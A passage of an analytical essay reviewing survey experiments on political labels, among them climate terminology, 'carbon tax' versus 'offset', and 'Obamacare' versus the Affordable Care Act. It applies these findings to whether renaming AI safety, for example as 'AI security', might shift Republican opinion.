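| 2016 | 65.5% | 74.4% | 94.4%, 94.3% | 28.9, 19.9 points |

The effect among Republicans shrank from 16 points to 13 to 9, but the 2016 question was worded differently and offered fewer answers, so the figures may not show a trend.

All these figures concern whether people think something exists. Support for action is closer to what matters for AI, and the label affected that much less. In the 2012 survey, 69.1% wanted the government to regulate greenhouse gases to reduce "global warming" and 71.9% to reduce "climate change", a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among Republicans, support was 50.8% for "global warming" and 60.6% for "climate change" when the question about regulation came straight after the one about belief. The difference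 disappeared when a question about scientists' views came in between. The researchers had run many comparisons and treated this result cautiously. People who had just doubted "global warming" may only have wanted to sound consistent.

Gallup compared the two terms in 2014 and found only modest differences, whatever people's party or ideology. *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"* (Soutter and Mõttus, 2020) then repeated the 2009 procedure in a preregistered study of 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Belief was 88.8% for "climate change" and 88.0% for "global warming", according to The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change"* (2020), and the wording had no effect among conservatives either. The questions kept the difference between "going up" and "changing", which should have made an effect more likely, so its absence is more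 striking.

Other recent tests found similar results. Stefkovics and Zenovitz surveyed about 30,000 people in 30 European countries and found slightly more belief in "climate change" than in "global warming". The term made no difference to how worried people were, and people on the left and right reacted alike. In *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu (2024) tested ten terms, including "global boiling", on 6,132 people. None changed what people were willing to do, whatever their ideology.

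Unfamiliar terms may even do harm. The Conversation's *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024) describes a survey of 5,137 Americans in which "climate justice" tended to do worst, probably in part because few people knew the term. Members of both parties responded similarly.

*The Psychologist* suggests that words matter less once an issue becomes political, because people then hold their opinions more firmly. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains the failed replication. Researchers also disagree about who is most open to a new label. *Climate Change Versus Global Warming* (2016) suggests it is people whose beliefs don't match their political identity, and its experiment found stronger effects among independents and people who weren't engaged with the subject. A reanalysis of the 2012 data instead found the effect among all Republicans, especially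 the most committed.

### Taxes under another name

In 2010, psychologists at Columbia University reported a much larger effect. In their first experiment, 245 people read about a programme that would raise the price of products that cause carbon emissions and spend the money on cleaner energy or carbon capture. Some read that the surcharge was a "carbon tax" and others that it was a "carbon offset". They then chose between cheaper and more expensive versions of the same product. A cross-country flight, for example, cost $345 without the surcharge and $352 with it.

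Republicans chose the more expensive product 53% of the time when the surcharge was labelled an offset, but only 13% of the time when it was labelled a tax. For Democrats the figures were 56% and 50%. Only about 60 participants were Republicans, so each Republican figure comes from roughly 30 people. The offset and tax groups also read slightly different sentences about the programme's purpose.

The second experiment, with 337 people, varied only the word "offset" or "tax". Among Republicans, 58% chose the more expensive flight when the charge was called an offset and 26% when it was called a tax, while the figures for Democrats were 64% and 62%. Independents moved almost as much as Republicans. This is a true equivalency frame and the best evidence that a single word can split the parties.

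The psychologists explained the result with query theory, which holds that people weigh options by asking themselves a series of questions, such as why they should buy the cheaper ticket and then why they should buy the more expensive one. The first question gets a fuller answer because the thoughts it brings up interfere with later ones. A label can therefore change a decision by changing which question comes first.

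Participants in the second experiment typed their thoughts as they decided. Republicans who saw the word "tax" tended to begin with reasons to buy the cheaper ticket, while those who saw "offset" began much as Democrats did. The order and balance of people's thoughts explained much of the party difference. Mood did not explain it, since the word "tax" didn't measurably worsen anyone's mood.

Participants in a third experiment were told which reasons to list first. The party difference disappeared when they had to use the order that didn't come naturally. But only 46% of the Republicans asked to start with reasons for the taxed ticket managed to do so. Those who did may have disliked taxes less to begin with, so this result is weaker support for the theory than it appears.

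The choices were also hypothetical. When people in the first experiment said whether the surcharge should be compulsory, which is closer to a question about legislation, the label shifted their answers in the same direction but by less. Relabelling climate change showed the same pattern.

There is less evidence that the "death tax", the most famous relabelling in American politics, changed public opinion. Republicans used the name for years in their campaign against the estate tax, and many people credit it with turning the public against the tax. In 2002 the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked some respondents about the "estate tax" and others about the "death tax". Large majorities wanted to abolish it under either name, and the name made little difference. Both versions of the question also described it as a tax on large inheritances, which may have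 weakened the label's effect, but the difference was still much smaller than the popular account implies.

### "Obamacare" and the "Affordable Care Act"

The health law Obama signed in 2010 is a clearer test of relabelling than climate change because its two names refer to the same thing. In November 2013 Gallup asked four random groups about the law, wording the question differently for each. Approval was 45% for the "Affordable Care Act" and 38% for "Obamacare", according to Gallup's *What's in a Name?*.

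Most Republicans disliked the Affordable Care Act under either name, but more disliked it as "Obamacare". In a Fox News poll reported in MPR News' *'Obamacare' or 'Affordable Care Act'?* (2013), 75% of Republicans viewed the "Affordable Care Act" unfavourably and 83% viewed "Obamacare" unfavourably. The name may have a larger effect on strong disapproval. In a Morning Consult experiment described by NPR Illinois (2017), about 60% of Republicans strongly disapproved of the "Affordable Care Act", compared with 80% for "Obamacare".

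"Obamacare" attracts some people and puts off others, unlike "tax", which simply puts off many Republicans. The *Kaiser Health Tracking Poll* (2013), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, found that both favourable and unfavourable views were more common when the law was called "Obamacare" rather than the "health reform law", and that Democrats were more enthusiastic. In a CNBC poll the same year, 29% supported "Obamacare" and 46% opposed it, while 22% supported the "ACA" and 37% opposed it, according to Truthdig's *Poll Pits Obamacare vs. the Affordable Care Act*. In total, 75% took a side on "Obamacare" and 59% on the "ACA". People could tell from the president's name whose law it was, and for many that was enough to form an opinion.

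Ignorance explains part of this, but probably not all. In a January 2017 survey reported by Fortune (2017), 72% of Republicans said they knew that Obamacare and the Affordable Care Act were the same. The other 28% could have produced a 20-point difference on their own only if most of them had changed their answer because of the name. More likely, some people who knew the two were the same law still felt angrier when they read Obama's name.

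Another Morning Consult poll asked about expanding Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. When the question mentioned the Affordable Care Act, only 36% of Republicans wanted all states to expand it, according to The New Republic's *Survey*. *Americans Like Obamacare — Just Don't Call it "Obamacare"* (2014) reports that mentioning the law cut Republican support by 15 points, so about 51% must have been in favour without it. The question that left out the law also said expansion would benefit adults below the poverty line, which could account for some of the difference. Still, the law's neutral name seems to have put Republicans off, because a neutral name helps less once people know which party it belongs to.

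The law's name still mattered ten years after it passed. In July 2020, Haeder and Sylvester described the law to 6,066 Americans, randomly calling it the 2010 health reform law, the ACA or Obamacare. They found that the label could widen the gap between the parties (*Stability and policy threats*, 2024). According to the abstract, this was also true of the law's individual parts, but their university's account, Kellett's *A decade later, Obamacare remains a political battlefield*, limits the effect to the law as a whole. If Kellett is right, people judge a specific benefit on its merits even when they react to the name of the law that provides it.

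Wording can still matter after an issue becomes political. Health care was as political as any issue in America, and "Obamacare" still had an effect, probably because the word contains a leader's name, which makes it an elite cue as well as a label.

### What happens when leaders take sides

Experiments on party cues test how much a policy's content matters to people once they know where their party stands. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students generous and strict welfare programmes and told some of them which party supported each. Among students who weren't told, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. Those who were told followed their party almost regardless of what the programme offered, and denied that the party had influenced them.

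The political scientist John Bullock reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). When people learned a fair amount about a policy, its content affected their opinions at least as much as party cues did. The two results are compatible, because Bullock agreed that people rarely have that much information. Most voters know little about most bills, and a party's position matters most to people in that situation.

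Attaching a different leader to a policy can also change what people base their opinions on. *The Spillover of Racialization into Health Care* (Tesler, 2012) reports an experiment in which racial attitudes influenced people's views of health policies more when the policies were presented as Obama's than when the same policies were presented as Bill Clinton's.

A recent dispute shows how this may work outside an experiment. In 2025, Congress had to decide whether to extend tax credits that lower the cost of insurance under the health law. In June, before any debate in Congress, 63% of Republicans wanted to extend them, according to KFF's *Most of the Public Support Extending the ACA's Enhanced Premium Tax Credits*. By September it was 59% in KFF's polling. In the sixth week of a government shutdown over the credits, it was half, SSRS (2025) reported, while Democratic support had risen slightly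 to 94%. Republican support fell even though nobody had renamed the credits. The September dip may be noise, and costs or news coverage could have contributed to the later drop. But the pattern is what one would expect if Republicans were learning their party's position, though half of them still disagreed with it.

None of these studies tested what happens when a party leader attacks a policy's new name, so nobody knows how long a relabelling would survive. In January 2014 Trump tweeted that "global warming HOAXSTERS" had been forced to adopt the term "climate change" because the weather was so cold, although a Republican strategist had recommended it more than a decade earlier. He presented the renaming as proof of dishonesty, and he could do the same to a new name for AI safety. But "climate change" still had its advantage after the tweet, in the October 2016 survey.

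Partisan feeling can also stop a frame from working. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, Republicans became less supportive of redistribution when they thought about COVID-19 mainly affecting Black and Hispanic communities. After the 2020 election made party loyalties more prominent, the same framing no longer changed their support. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments tested an emphasis frame on a different subject.

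### When a new label might help AI safety

The experiments suggest that a new label works best when the audience already dislikes the old word, knows little about the subject, and hasn't heard its leaders discuss it. This is an inference from separate results, since no experiment varied all three conditions.

| Condition | AI in 2024 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The audience already dislikes the word | True of some investors and politicians, with little sign of it among voters | True of many conservative politicians, but polls don't show it among most Republican voters |
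| People know little about the subject | Yes | Less so, though many voters still have weak opinions |
| Leaders haven't taken a position | Partly: the Republican platform attacked Biden's order, but Trump had not yet called the dangers a hoax | No, though Republican leaders contradict one another |

A new name might have been easy to establish in 2024, but ordinary Republicans gave little sign of needing one. By late 2026 conservative politicians had more reason to want one, but Trump had called the dangers a "hoax" and was treating word choice as a test of loyalty. This problem may be common, because voters often learn to dislike a political term when their leaders attack it, and by then those leaders are paying attention to whatever replaces it. "Offset" avoided the problem because Republicans disliked taxes in general and no party seems to have claimed the new word.

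Trump's position is less of an obstacle because his party is not united behind it. Senate leaders want guardrails for the most advanced models, and Trump himself has signed an order on testing them. In September, many Republicans were unsure what they thought of his handling of AI. Some hold views on regulation that are now in tension with their loyalty to him, and one of the climate experiments suggests that such people may be unusually sensitive to labels.

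However, support among voters doesn't have much room to grow. If 84% of Republicans already support testing important AI programs before release, a better name can add at most 16 points. Democrats' answers about the climate may have barely changed for the same reason, since nearly all of them already believed it was changing.

These experiments say little about legislators and their staff, who know far more about the subject than the people who took part.

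The health-law results also suggest that "AI security" could do well among Republicans because they associate it with Trump, regardless of its meaning. Trump put "security" in the title of his June 2026 order on testing, and the word may gain a little support from that association, much as "Obamacare" gained support among Democrats from its association with Obama. The term could lose this advantage as soon as Trump turned against it.
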